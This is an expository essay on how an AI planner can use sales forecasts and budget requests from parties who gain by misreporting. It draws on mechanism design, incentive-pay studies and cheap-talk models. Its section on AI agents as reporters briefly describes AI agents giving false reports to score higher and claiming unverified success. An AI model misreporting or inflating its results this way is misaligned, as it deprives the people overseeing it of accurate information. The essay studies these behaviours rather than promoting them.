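# How an AI Planner Should Weigh Reports from Parties Who Gain by Misreporting

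## The planner, the reporters and the reasons to misreport

Most planning decisions rest on facts that the planner cannot see. A head office decides how much to produce, for example, but its sales teams talk to the customers. Economists call this asymmetric information. If the better-informed side has a stake in the decision, it may have reason to misreport. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that work despite this, and Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 economics prize for their work on it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) traces the field to Hurwicz's 1960 definition of a mechanism, in which participants send messages to a centre and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. An AI system that sets production or hands out budgets is a centre of this kind.

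Suppose a firm sells one product in three regions, North, East and West. Each quarter, an AI planner decides how many units to make for each region, what sales target to set for each regional team, and which of the teams' proposed projects to fund. The planner has the firm's past sales and whatever the teams choose to report.

The *planner* is whoever receives the reports and makes the decision, here the AI. A *reporter* is any party that reports to the planner and is affected by the decision, such as the North team. *Private information* is what a reporter knows but the planner cannot observe directly. For example, North may know that its largest customer is about to change suppliers.

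Suppose North knows that next quarter's demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 800 and 1,200 units. The firm loses as much on a unit it fails to supply as on a unit left over, so a planner with North's knowledge would make 1,000. North's staff earn a $10 commission on every unit they sell and pay nothing for leftovers, so they would like 1,200. The *reporter's bias* is the difference between the decision the reporter wants and the one the planner would make with the same information, which here is 200 units. This bias comes from the pay plan and exists whether or not North misreports.

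### One team, two directions

The direction of North's bias depends on how the planner uses its forecast. Suppose the planner uses the forecast only to set North's sales target, and the team gains $10 for each unit it sells above target and loses $10 for each unit below. North then gains $10 for every unit it cuts from its forecast. The forecasting textbook chapter *Human judgment* calls this sandbagging. If the planner instead uses the forecast to allocate stock, North gains by inflating it, which the chapter calls hedging. Hedging is a form of *padding*, which means reporting more need, cost or promise than one believes there is. Teams also gain by padding when their reports decide headcount or project money.

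Suppose the planner makes as many units as North forecasts and also uses the forecast as North's target, with a target bonus of *t* dollars a unit. Raising the forecast by one unit costs North *t* dollars for certain and earns it 10 + *t* dollars if the extra unit sells. North therefore does best with the forecast at which the chance of demand exceeding it equals *t*/(10 + *t*). That forecast is about 1,067 units with a $5 bonus and 900 with a $30 bonus. With a $10 bonus, the incentives to raise and lower the forecast cancel, and North serves its own interest by reporting the honest midpoint of 1,000.

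North knows the same things about its market in all three cases. A planner that did not know about the bonus and saw the forecast fall from 1,067 to 900 would conclude that demand had dropped. So the planner needs to know everything the reporter *thinks* the report will decide, because that belief shapes the number.

### Error, bias, misreport and selective truth

Suppose North forecasts demand of 1,150 and actual demand is 1,000. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, sort the causes of bad forecasts into three groups: honest mistakes or delusion, strategic deception, and bad luck. For a planner, it helps to group the causes slightly differently, by the evidence each leaves in the record.

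An *honest error* is an unbiased miss. Over many quarters, North's honest errors fall on both sides of the outcome and average close to zero, whatever the forecast was for. The planner can learn very little from one quarter, because demand in the example lands more than 100 units from the midpoint half the time, even when North has perfect knowledge and reports truthfully.

A reporter with a *systematic bias* believes the number they report, but their numbers tend to err in one direction. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount an experiment in which psychology students predicted how long their honours theses would take. The students needed 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, although no budget depended on their answers. *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (Oliva and Watson, 2006) lists departmental "blind spots" alongside incentives as a source of bias in firms.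 The planner can observe this kind of bias as an average error that stays above or below zero and doesn't change when the stakes do.

A *strategic misreport* is a report that differs from what the reporter believes in a way that benefits the reporter. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) uses intent to distinguish strategic misrepresentation, which is lying, from optimism, which is self-deception, and says the two need different remedies. The planner cannot see intent, but it can check whether the direction of the bias changes with the reporter's interest. The best sign is a forecast that runs low when it is used to set the reporter's target and high when it is used to set stock levels. The size of the reporter's stake is a weaker clue. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that bias is mainly cognitive in small projects, which top management ignores,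 and mainly political in big strategic ones. A planner can use this as a starting guess, but not as a test of a particular team, because people also talk themselves into believing their own pitch.

One project can contain both kinds. The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400 percent more than its published budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote the architect's son, Kim Utzon, as saying that the published figure was an eighth of the real budget, so the true overrun was about 100 percent and the rest was politics. A planner with only the published budget and the final bill could not have separated the two.

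In the last case, *selective truth*, every statement is true. North tries a new product in ten shops, it sells well in three, and the funding proposal accurately describes only those three. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) studies this as a persuasion game, in which an interested party supplies verifiable information but may leave some out. Checking North's claims won't reveal the omission, so the planner has to ask how many shops tried the product. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who announces one test, can then run more in private, and shows only the results it likes. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra tests were possible, and the sender would be tempted to run them, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the announced test. North may therefore benefit from letting the planner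 see the full list of shops.

Leaving something out does not prove a motive to mislead, though, because any short report omits something. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies AI specialists whose reports to a coordinator are accurate but short. A specialist with room for one fact can say whether a particular outside provider is available, or whether any provider is. Both answers are true, but they leave the coordinator with different work to do.

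*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines these distinctions formally. A truthful report preserves everything the reporter saw that matters for the task. *Withholding* is sending a message that reveals strictly less than that. A *false report* is a message that truthful reporting would never produce. Either one is *strategic* if it raises the reporter's expected payoff and leaves the system no better off than the truth would. Applying these definitions requires knowing what the reporter saw, which experimenters know but a planner dealing with a human sales team usually does not.

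Sorting the cases matters because a remedy for one can backfire in another. If North is sincerely 10 percent too hopeful, the planner only has to scale its forecasts down. But if North is padding on purpose and learns of the correction, it can pad more. *Human judgment* gives the same warning about statistical corrections in general.

### Why the planner can neither ignore nor believe

Suppose the midpoint of North's demand varies each quarter, anywhere between 600 and 1,400 units, and only North knows where it is. With honest reports, the planner would still miss demand by 100 units on average because of noise that North can't foresee either. If the planner ignores North and always makes 1,000 units, the average miss is about 217, slightly worse than the 200 it would get by believing a North that always adds 200. If the planner knew about the added 200 and subtracted it, the average miss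 would fall to 100.

*Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017) found the same pattern in real forecasts at a drug company. Forecasts for four products were 16.2 percent too high on average, but they still rose and fell with demand.

Believing the teams' requests also changes what the teams do next. Suppose capacity is 3,000 units and the planner divides it in proportion to requests. If three teams each request 1,200 units, they get 1,000 each. A team that requests 1,500 while the others stay at 1,200 gets 1,154. The others will notice and have a reason to inflate their own requests.

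*Information Reliability in Supply Chains* (Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gurbuz, 2016) analyses a nearly identical situation, in which regional managers report to a central planner. In its model, universal truth-telling is not generally stable, because at least one manager gains by misreporting unless either the competition for stock or the uncertainty about demand is removed. In the laboratory experiments, managers misreported even when they held identical local information, so that a mismatch between reports could expose a lie. Yet sharing forecasts raised profit above the no-sharing level in every version of the experiment. That is fairly strong support for listening to biased reporters, at least where they know something the planner does not. Where they know little, the planner can reasonably ignore their reports. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* recommends reference class forecasting,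 which predicts from the outcomes of similar past projects instead of the proposer's estimate.

### Four responses

A planner that wants to use the reports without being at their mercy can do four things.

It can *discount*, which means adjusting a report for the reporter's likely bias, as in subtracting North's 200 units.

The planner can use *transfers*, which are payments, charges or credits that depend on reports or outcomes. For example, it can charge North $5 for each unit by which North's forecast is off.

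The planner can *change the decision rule* so that a false report no longer gets the reporter what it wants. It might base North's target on growth in East and West instead of on North's own forecast.

The planner can also *check*, by comparing North's forecast with signed orders or later sales. Payment often depends on checking. In the model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), an agent that earns a bonus for success claims success every time if nobody verifies its results.

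A scheme of payments and rules is *incentive compatible* if truthful reporting is in each reporter's interest, at least when the others are truthful. Suppose North and East both see the same market trend, and the planner rewards each for matching the other's report of it. North does best to tell the truth if East does, but if East pads its report, North does best to pad too. A scheme is *strategyproof*, which is a stronger condition, if truthful reporting is best for each reporter whatever the others report. The target that depends only on East and West is strategyproof for North because North's report cannot change it.

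Incentive compatibility is hard to achieve because a small lie loses the liar very little. The Nobel Prize account illustrates this with a piano. Erika, who owns it, and Peter, who may buy it, each name a price, and if his is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If Erika asks slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she loses only the sales where Peter's offer falls in the narrow gap, and those would have earned her almost nothing. On every other sale, she gets a higher price. Her gain grows in proportion to the exaggeration and her loss with its square, so some exaggeration always raises her expected profit. Peter bids less than his true value for the same reason. If their private values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then in the best outcome this auction can reach, they trade only when Peter values the piano at least a quarter more than Erika does. Seven in sixteen of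 the sales that would have helped both are lost. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary scheme between the two can capture every worthwhile trade. A planner with its own budget has more options because it can spend money to reward honesty.

### When the reporters are AI agents

The three regional teams could instead be three AI agents, each with access to one region's data. The planner can usually infer a person's bias from their pay plan, but an AI agent earns no commission. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects for this reason to applying incentive design for people to machines, because incentives work by appealing to self-interest and the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation. On that view, the planner should expect more honest mistakes and less deliberate misreporting from AI agents than from people.

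Su's experiment gives this some support. Across 240 runs with two language models, mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the agents completed their tasks. Changing the agents' computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, but this is weak evidence about motives, since more computing power would help even an agent that had none. Su also measured task success, and the tasks did not test honesty.

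Promising an agent a reward is also different from giving it a goal. When Huang and colleagues prompted a relay agent to maximise the team's score first and its own score second, 72 of its 128 reports were false. An agent prompted to win funding for North has a bias as definite as any salesperson's. The firm can read that prompt and, if it owns the agent, rewrite it, which is much easier than renegotiating a commission plan. Biases from training are harder to find. If training rewarded an agent whenever someone approved its proposals, it may oversell under any prompt, and the firm will have no document that records the bias. The firm can at least log everything the agent read before it reported, so that much less of the agent's information is private.

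The other difference is that an AI agent can be copied and run again. The planner could give two copies of North's agent the same sales data, tell one that its forecast will set the target and the other that its forecast will set the stock, and compare the answers. A human team given both versions would recognize the test at once. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) covers the general case, in which one party can give up some of its payoff to simulate another before dealing with it.

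Whether simulation builds trust depends on what it reveals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, each side makes $20,000, and if it defects, it keeps her money. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first. If the simulation shows exactly what the robot will do, both sides can end up better off than with no deal. If it shows only the odds, Bob can use a robot that cooperates about 83 percent of the time, just often enough to make lending better for Alice than refusing. Alice then never earns back her $2,000, so she stops simulating, and the deal collapses.

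Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so reruns tend to give a planner odds of this second kind. Kovařík and colleagues found a solution for cases where Alice can also make a smaller, safer loan. A robot that cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time then gets only the smaller loan, which gives Bob a reason to keep its cooperation rate above that level. A planner can use this solution if it can fund half of North's project, rather than only approve or refuse it.

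## How sales forecasts and budgets are gamed in firms

Among people who gain by misreporting, researchers know most about employees whose bonuses depend on a target. Suppose North's staff get $10,000 if they sell at least their target for the quarter, and the planner uses their own forecast as the target. Demand is still equally likely to be anywhere from 800 to 1,200 units. If North honestly forecasts 1,000, it has a 50 percent chance of the bonus, worth $5,000 on average. If it forecasts 900, the chance rises to 75 percent. Each unit North cuts from its forecast adds $25 to its expected bonus, until the bonus becomes certain at 800 units. The only limit on this sandbagging is how low a forecast the planner will accept.

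Teams that compete for scarce stock can gain by padding their requests, as the earlier capacity example showed. Suppose North has no target and earns its $10 commission on each unit it sells, and the planner divides 2,400 units in proportion to requests. If all three teams request 1,000, each gets 800 and North earns $8,000. If North requests 1,200 and the others still request 1,000, North gets 900, sells 887.5 on average, and earns an average of $8,875. Teams that compete for capital have a similar incentive. A team that needs $100,000 for a project and expects to get 80 percent of what it requests has a reason to ask for $125,000.

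A bonus threshold also gives people a reason to move sales between periods. Suppose the planner sets a target of 1,000 units and pays North $10,000 for each quarter it reaches that target. If North is heading for 980 units this quarter and 1,050 next quarter, it can earn two bonuses instead of one by persuading customers to take 20 units early. If it is heading for 850 and then 960, this quarter's bonus is out of reach, but it can earn next quarter's by delaying 40 units of orders until then.

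| What the planner does | What North earns honestly | What North does instead | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $10,000 for reaching a target equal to North's forecast | $5,000 on average | Forecasts 900, not 1,000 | $2,500 |
| Pays $10 a unit and shares scarce stock by request | $8,000 | Requests 1,200, not 1,000 | $875 |
| Pays $10,000 a quarter for 1,000 units; sales heading for 980, then 1,050 | $10,000 | Brings 20 units forward | $10,000 |
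| Pays the same bonus; sales heading for 850, then 960 | $0 | Delays 40 units | $10,000 |

In both of the last two rows, the firm sells no more in total over the two quarters, and it may have given customers discounts to change their dates.

### Jensen's case against paying for targets

The Harvard economist Michael Jensen argues in *Paying People to Lie* (2003) that tying pay to budgets damages a firm because managers lie when they negotiate the target and then distort the business to hit it. Their bosses expect the lie and demand more than they believe possible, so nobody has a reason to say what they really expect.

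Jensen describes one company's budget year. In May, finance executives worked back from Wall Street analysts' estimates to a profit target for the whole company. In June, the division heads sent in forecasts they were confident of meeting, and the total fell well short of the target. The chief executive and the division presidents spent July haggling over the gap, and the better negotiator took on less of it. Business units then fought over shared costs, because other departments could account for as much as 60 percent of a unit's expenses. When the units presented their plans in September, they emphasized why they might fail, because a convincing case tended to lower the target.

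For five years, one division asked for a lower target because it needed to redesign a product. Management refused each time, and the redesign never began. In 1998 the division lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the redesign could have prevented. Over five years, the company met its profit target, but revenue and expenses were always at least 10 percent off plan. Managers usually cut research and investment to offset revenue shortfalls, and they collected their bonuses. Anyone who compared only planned and actual profit would have thought the planning was excellent.

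Jensen proposes keeping budgets but not using them to decide pay or promotion. Pay would be a fixed amount plus a fixed rate for each unit of results, both set independently of the budget. If North earns $10 a unit, 950 units add $9,500 to its pay whether the target was 900 or 1,000, so North gains nothing by arguing the target down. Moving a sale to a different quarter changes when North is paid for it, but not how much.

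Pay has to rise in a straight line with sales, because any bend in the line again rewards people for shifting sales between periods. In 2001, Chrysler paid its dealers nothing extra if they sold less than 75 percent of a monthly target, but above that level the payment per car rose in steps, reaching $500 for dealers who exceeded 110 percent. Under such a plan, one terrible month and one excellent month pay more than two average ones. Chrysler's sales fell 18 percent that April, while the industry's fell about 10 percent, and Jensen suspects that dealers who saw they would miss the target delayed sales until May.

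Jensen guesses that ending these games could raise productivity by 50 to 100 percent where they exist. That figure deserves little weight because it rests mainly on one researcher's notes from working in a machine shop, published in 1952. Jensen also fairly cites the goal-setting research that supports targets. About 90 percent of more than 500 studies found that goals improved performance, and one survey put the average gain in real organisations at 16 percent. Those studies rarely measured the harm from gaming, so they don't settle whether targets are worth having.

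### Sales at the end of the year

If bonus thresholds make people shift sales between periods, sales should change around the dates when firms calculate bonuses. *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts* (Oyer, 1998) tested this with the sales of American manufacturers between 1985 and 1992. Firms end their fiscal years in different months, which helps to separate the effect of bonuses from seasonal changes such as Christmas. Sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the start. For office machines, the rise was 4.3 percent and the following fall was 4.4 percent. For computers, the rise was 5.3 percent and the fall was 6.4 percent.

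A rise in sales followed by an equal fall looks like orders that merely changed dates, but Oyer could not see the pay plans. *Effort or timing* (Steenburgh, 2008) had the pay plans for 2,570 salespeople at a large office-equipment company, along with monthly records from 1999 to 2001. The company paid both quarterly and annual bonuses. When the analysis left out the quarterly bonuses, January's fall appeared larger than December's rise, as if the annual bonus only shifted orders. When it included them, the January fall cancelled only 41 percent of the December rise, and no significant fall followed the quarterly bonuses. Steenburgh concludes that the bonuses mainly made people work harder. However, the products were expensive and took long negotiations to sell, which probably made orders hard to shift from one period to another.

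Salespeople who time deals to raise their commissions can cost a firm money when they also control the price. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied a software company whose commission rate rose with sales. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more, and the mispricing cost the company 6 to 8 percent of its revenue.

In the closest thing to a field test of Jensen's remedy, Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) persuaded a drug company in an emerging market to replace its lump-sum quarterly bonus with a commission in 458 sales territories. The new plan paid 8.33 percent of sales above a quota 30 percent lower than the old one, so a team that just reached the old quota earned the same under either plan. The plan only approximated Jensen's straight line, because sales below the new quota still earned no commission.

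Under the old bonus, teams that had met their quota early sold about a third less in the last month of the quarter and about a third more in the month after. Under the commission, that pattern nearly vanished. Kishore and colleagues also estimate that sales per person rose by about 24 percent. This estimate is less certain because every territory switched at once, leaving no comparison group. Without statistical adjustment, the rise in quarterly sales per person was about 10 percent.

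The commission also led salespeople to neglect work that earned them nothing. They were supposed to visit doctors, which built demand in the long run, and pharmacies, which produced immediate sales. After the switch, average doctor visits fell from 10.1 to 7.9 a day and pharmacy visits rose from 4.9 to 6.7.

### Planning still needs a forecast

Straight-line pay also gives salespeople nothing for the work of forecasting. Jensen expects budgets to be honest once pay no longer depends on them. He gives the example of a drinks company whose regional sales chief forecast low to get an easy target, and the region ran out of the company's main product over a holiday season. Straight-line pay would have removed the chief's reason to forecast low.

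Jensen's remedy does not remove the reason to overstate a forecast. In the earlier example, North's forecast set both its target and its stock, and only the target bonus gave North a reason to keep the forecast down. The remedy removes that bonus, so North would forecast 1,200 units, the most it could possibly sell, because it earns commission on every sale and pays nothing for leftovers. The remedy produces honest forecasts only if nothing else the team cares about depends on the forecast.

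Scheele models the general case with a sales department that earns a fixed amount per unit sold and has no target. If everyone cares only about money and nobody is penalized for forecast errors, the sales department inflates its forecast so freely that the production side learns nothing from it.

Forecasts also ran high at the drug company that Scheele's dissertation studies under the name PharmaCo. Product managers earned bonuses for revenue and market share, and their forecasts determined supply. A demand manager said that product managers always added a buffer to their forecasts because running out of stock was the only consequence they felt.

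In January 2010, PharmaCo added forecast accuracy to the bonuses of product managers in one European country. Accuracy determined 6 percent of a bonus worth 12 percent of salary, or only about 0.7 percent of salary. Scheele compared forecasts made in the year before the announcement with those made in the year after the change, measuring accuracy as 100 percent minus the percentage error. For consumer products, average accuracy rose from 55.2 to 62.6 percent, and the share of forecasts above actual demand fell from 68.6 to 55.4 percent. An unbiased forecaster would exceed demand about 50 percent of the time. Forecasts for prescription medicines improved less, with accuracy rising from 71.0 to 72.2 percent and the share of high forecasts falling from 58.0 to 52.6 percent.

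The study had no comparison country, and a government price cut disrupted prescription orders during the second year. Money may not have been the main reason the forecasts changed. The share of high forecasts had already dropped in the six months between the announcement and the start of the new bonus terms, although seasonal effects may have distorted that period. The head of product management thought the crucial change was that managers now had to answer to a superior for their accuracy and disliked admitting a miss. A planner might get part of the benefit just by showing each team its record. Rewarding accuracy enough to outweigh a commission takes a carefully designed formula, which a later section on paying for accurate forecasts covers.

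### The ratchet effect

If a planner sets each target from past sales instead of forecasts, the sales become a report, which North can distort by holding back sales. Under a *ratchet*, good results now raise later targets. The *ratchet effect* occurs when people expect this and hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled this formally, with an enterprise that weighs today's reward for good performance against tougher targets later.

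Suppose North normally just meets its quarterly target, and gains $10 for each unit above it and loses $10 for each unit below. When North beats the target, the planner raises it by half the excess and never lowers it again. In the first quarter of the year, North gets a one-time chance to sell 100 extra units. The sale would earn North $1,000 that quarter, but the target would then rise by 50 units, costing North $500 in each of the three remaining quarters. North would end up $500 worse off, so it turns down the sale, and the planner never learns that the demand existed.

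In this example, pay follows a straight line within each quarter, and the damage comes from changing that line between quarters. Jensen recognises the problem and suggests fixing the lines several years ahead. That protects effort, but it also stops the planner from adjusting pay based on what it learns in the meantime.

Bouwens and Kroos, in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, found this kind of holding back among retail store managers. Managers who had done well for three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth, and those who cut back were more likely to beat the next year's target. Senior managers may be different. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found that targets rose after good results, yet managers rated their new targets as easier. Apparently their firms raised targets by less than the managers'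 prospects had improved. So a planner can learn from good results without penalizing the team for them, if it leaves the team some of the gain and the team trusts it to keep doing so.

Outside information also helps. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) describes laboratory experiments in which participants held back substantially, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated this. Carmen Aranda, Javier Arellano and Tony Dávila studied five years of targets at a large travel company. According to IESE Business School, they concluded that targets based on comparable peers work better than targets based only on a person's own past performance. If sales in East and West determine North's target, North can sell the extra 100 units without raising its own target.

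### People often lie less than it would pay them to

All of these calculations assume that North misleads whenever it is profitable, but people often don't. The standard starting point in accounting is *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (2001), by John Evans, Lynn Hannan, Ranjani Krishnan and Donald Moser. Participants in their experiments played managers who knew a project's cost, reported a cost to headquarters and could keep the difference. A purely selfish manager would always report the highest cost allowed, but many participants gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly. They generally did not lie more when lying paid more. They were less honest under a contract that gave managers a smaller share of the surplus.

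This fits the record at PharmaCo, where forecasts were too high but still followed demand. It also means that a planner that corrects every report as if it were the most profitable lie will overcorrect many of them. Experiments on trust in forecasts, discussed in the next section, suggest the same.

People also misreport for reasons other than money. Jensen cites a laboratory study by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma of people who had narrowly missed a goal and could lie about their performance. They lied 48 percent of the time when they were paid for reaching the goal, and 34.8 percent when they had a goal but no payment. Among people told only to do their best, the rate was 14.8 percent in similar circumstances. On these figures, removing the payment but keeping the goal would eliminate only about 40 percent of the extra lying that comes with a paid goal, compared with telling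 people to do their best. The study concerned reports of past results, which may differ from forecasts.

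## How far a biased report can be believed

The obvious way to discount an exaggerating team's reports is to subtract its average exaggeration, such as North's 200 units. Suppose North still wants 200 more units than the planner would make, but no more than that, because it now pays to store leftovers. If the midpoint is 1,000 and North reports 1,200, the planner subtracts 200 and correctly makes 1,000.

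Subtracting North's usual exaggeration of 200 units from its reports works until North learns of the correction. North wants 1,200 units when 1,000 would be enough, so it then reports 1,400, and the planner subtracts 200 and makes 1,200. Once the planner sees from its records that North exaggerated by 400, it subtracts 400, and North reports 1,600. As long as North knows the current correction, it can add that amount to the 1,200 it wants, so the planner makes 200 units too many every quarter, just as if it had believed North from the start. The correction also hurts honest teams, because a team that truthfully reports 1,000 gets 800 and has to exaggerate to get the right amount.

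The economist Rasmusen describes the general problem. A sender wants the receiver to believe that a number is some amount higher than it really is, and the receiver knows this. The receiver can correct the report by subtracting that amount only if the sender keeps reporting as though the receiver will believe the report.

The planner can therefore subtract a fixed habit of exaggerating, but not a strategy that adapts to the correction. Many reporters fall somewhere in between, because exaggerating has some downside for them, if only discomfort. Suppose North dislikes exaggerating by a given amount as much as it dislikes missing its preferred stock by that amount, and both dislikes grow with the square of the amount. Without a correction, North adds 100 units. If the planner subtracts 100, North adds 150. If the planner then subtracts 150, North adds 175, and the process settles at 200, where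 subtraction gives the planner the exact midpoint. If North minded exaggeration only a tenth as much, the process would settle at 2,000 units, more than North could ever sell. The planner can find out what kind of reporter it has by announcing a new correction and watching how much of the change the reporter matches.

### When a report costs nothing

*Cheap talk* is a report that takes no money or effort to send, that nobody can verify, and that triggers no payment. North therefore chooses which number to send only for its effect on the decision that follows. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a report can reveal, and most later work starts from their model.

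In the model, one reporter (here North) knows a single number (here the midpoint of demand), and the planner knows only how likely each value is. North sends a message, and the planner chooses the production level that is best for it given what it infers from the message. Neither can make a binding promise beforehand about how it will report or respond. Each side has one preferred production level for each midpoint, and both want more when demand is higher. North always wants more than the planner does, by at least some minimum amount, and both sides know by how much.

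Sobel and Crawford looked for equilibria, in which each side does the best it can given how the other behaves. In every equilibrium, North effectively splits the possible midpoints into a limited number of intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. If North writes "1,043", the planner learns no more than if North had written "high".

Wolitzky (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides. For any two production levels that North can bring about with different messages, there is a midpoint at which North is indifferent between them. North asks for the lower level when the midpoint is below this switching point and the higher level when it is above. At the switching point, North's preferred amount must lie between the two levels. The planner's preferred amount must also lie between them, because the planner chooses the lower level for midpoints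 below the switching point and the higher level for midpoints above it. If the two preferred amounts are 200 units apart, the production levels must be at least 200 units apart, so only a few fit into a limited range. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

### A bias of one-twentieth

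The usual worked example assumes that every value is equally likely and that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred action. Duke University (2025) teaches it with a regional manager who wants to invest more than the chief executive does. In North's case, the midpoint can be anywhere from 600 to 1,400 units. Suppose its bias is now only 40 units, or 1/20 of that 800-unit range.

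After each message, the planner produces the amount at the middle of the reported interval. At a boundary between two intervals, North must be indifferent between the two production levels, so the amount it wants, which is the boundary plus 40, must lie halfway between them. Each interval must therefore be wider than the one below it by 160 units, which is four times the bias. Four intervals would need at least 0 + 160 + 320 + 480 = 960 units, but the range is only 800. Three intervals fit, with boundaries 2/15 and 7/15 of the way up the range.

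| North's message | True midpoint | Planner makes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 to 707 | 653 |
| Medium | 707 to 973 | 840 |
| High | 973 to 1,400 | 1,187 |

If the midpoint is 950, North would like 990 units. Reporting "medium" gets it 840, which is 150 too few, while "high" would get it 1,187, which is 197 too many. North therefore truthfully reports "medium". The messages are credible because they are too coarse for North to exaggerate slightly, and a large exaggeration would bring it more stock than it wants. The low interval is the narrowest, so the planner learns most when a team that wants more stock admits that demand is weak.

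With these three messages, production is on average 83 units from the midpoint, whereas it would be 200 units away without any report. The same calculation gives these results for other biases.

| North's bias, in units | Most messages possible | Average distance from midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 38 |
| 40 | 3 | 83 |
| 80 | 2 | 116 |
| 200 or more | 1 | 200 |

Even a bias of 8 units leaves the planner 38 units off on average. With a bias of 200 units, which is a quarter of the range and the bias North had at the start of this section, only one message is left, so the planner may as well not ask. As the previous section explained, North is no better as a source if it earns commission and pays nothing for leftovers.

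These are the best outcomes cheap talk allows, and the planner may get less. There is always an equilibrium, called babbling, in which the planner ignores North and North therefore has no reason to say anything useful. Before North learns its demand, both sides would prefer the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky also describes an argument that it is the most plausible. If North has a bias of 40 and uses only two messages, a team with the lowest possible midpoint, 600, gets 760 units when it wants 640. It would rather admit to 600 and get 600, and the planner would have good reason to believe an admission against North's interest. With three messages, that team gets 653 and has nothing to gain by admitting to 600.

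### Changing what the planner asks or promises

Letting North talk for longer helps only slightly. Wolitzky gives an example that fits a bias of 80 units. North first says whether the midpoint is above 760. If it is, a random draw gives North a five-in-nine chance to say whether it is also above 920. The risk of being cut off makes a team with low demand more willing to say so at once. This cuts the planner's expected squared error by less than 3 percent compared with the best single message.

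The planner gains much more if it can make a binding promise. With a bias of 40, its best rule is to let North choose any production level up to 1,360. North then takes 40 units too many in most quarters, and the average distance from the midpoint is 38 units instead of 83. Even with a bias of 200, where North's reports alone are worthless, letting North choose up to 1,200 units reduces the distance from 200 to 150. The promise is hard to keep because when North picks 1,040, the planner can work out that the midpoint is 1,000 and will be tempted to make 1,000 instead. If it ever does, North will stop choosing honestly.

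Asking North to compare two things can also help, even if North always wants a yes. Suppose the planner can fund only one of North's two project proposals, and North doesn't care which. The value of each project, and of the planner's best alternative use of the money, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The planner learns nothing when North calls a project excellent, so it funds one of them half the time. If North instead says only which project is better, the planner can expect that project to be worth 2/3, and it funds North two-thirds of the time. North gains nothing by naming the wrong project. Wolitzky, whose version of this example has a seller and two goods, doubts that it is robust. If North's manager even slightly prefers one project for personal reasons, the answer may reflect that preference and not the quality of the projects.

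### Several reporters

A planner could also ask a second reporter who knows the same facts. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the true number and speak publicly, one after the other. Everyone in the model knows both experts' biases.

If both experts want more than the planner does, hearing from the more biased one as well never helps. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9 of the range, which for North's market would be 20 and 89 units. The less biased expert alone could send four distinct messages, leaving production 60 units off on average. In the equilibrium Krishna and Morgan calculate for both experts, the planner can still distinguish four intervals, but one covers two-thirds of the range, and production is about 100 units off on average. So if North's sales team and its account managers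 both want more stock, the planner should listen only to the less biased group.

Experts with opposed biases are more useful. A warehouse manager who wants less stock has a reason to contradict a sales team that overstates demand. Krishna and Morgan find that the planner always gains from hearing both experts, unless both are extremists or the extremist speaks last. This holds even if each expert alone would reveal nothing. When each speaks only once, the experts never reveal everything. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can lead them to do so.

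Consulting experts with opposite biases is not always best, though. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a second expert can help even if they are at least as biased as the first, and that the decision-maker prefers experts with equal biases to ones with opposite biases. In its model, the decision-maker can gain by committing to an "element of surprise". Which advisers a planner should choose therefore depends on what it can commit to doing with their answers.

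If two reporters answer at the same time, the planner could threaten to respond to any disagreement with a decision that both dislike. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) shows that such threats can produce full honesty in theory, but not if there is even a tiny chance that a reporter makes an innocent mistake. The planner would then have to treat the resulting mismatch as a sign of something extreme, without good reason.

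Battaglini's own solution requires a decision with at least two parts. Suppose the planner sets production of two products, A and B, and two teams both know the demand for each. Team A wants too much of product A but has no bias about B, and team B wants too much of product B but has no bias about A. The planner can ask team A about B and team B about A, and each team does best by telling the truth. The method also works when a team is biased about both products. If a team wants two extra units of A for every extra unit of B, the planner can ask it for demand for A minus twice demand for B, because the team's bias cancels out of that figure. A second team with a different mix of biases can supply another figure, and the planner can work out both demands from the two figures. The 2002 version, *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, states that full revelation is generally possible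 even if the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large.

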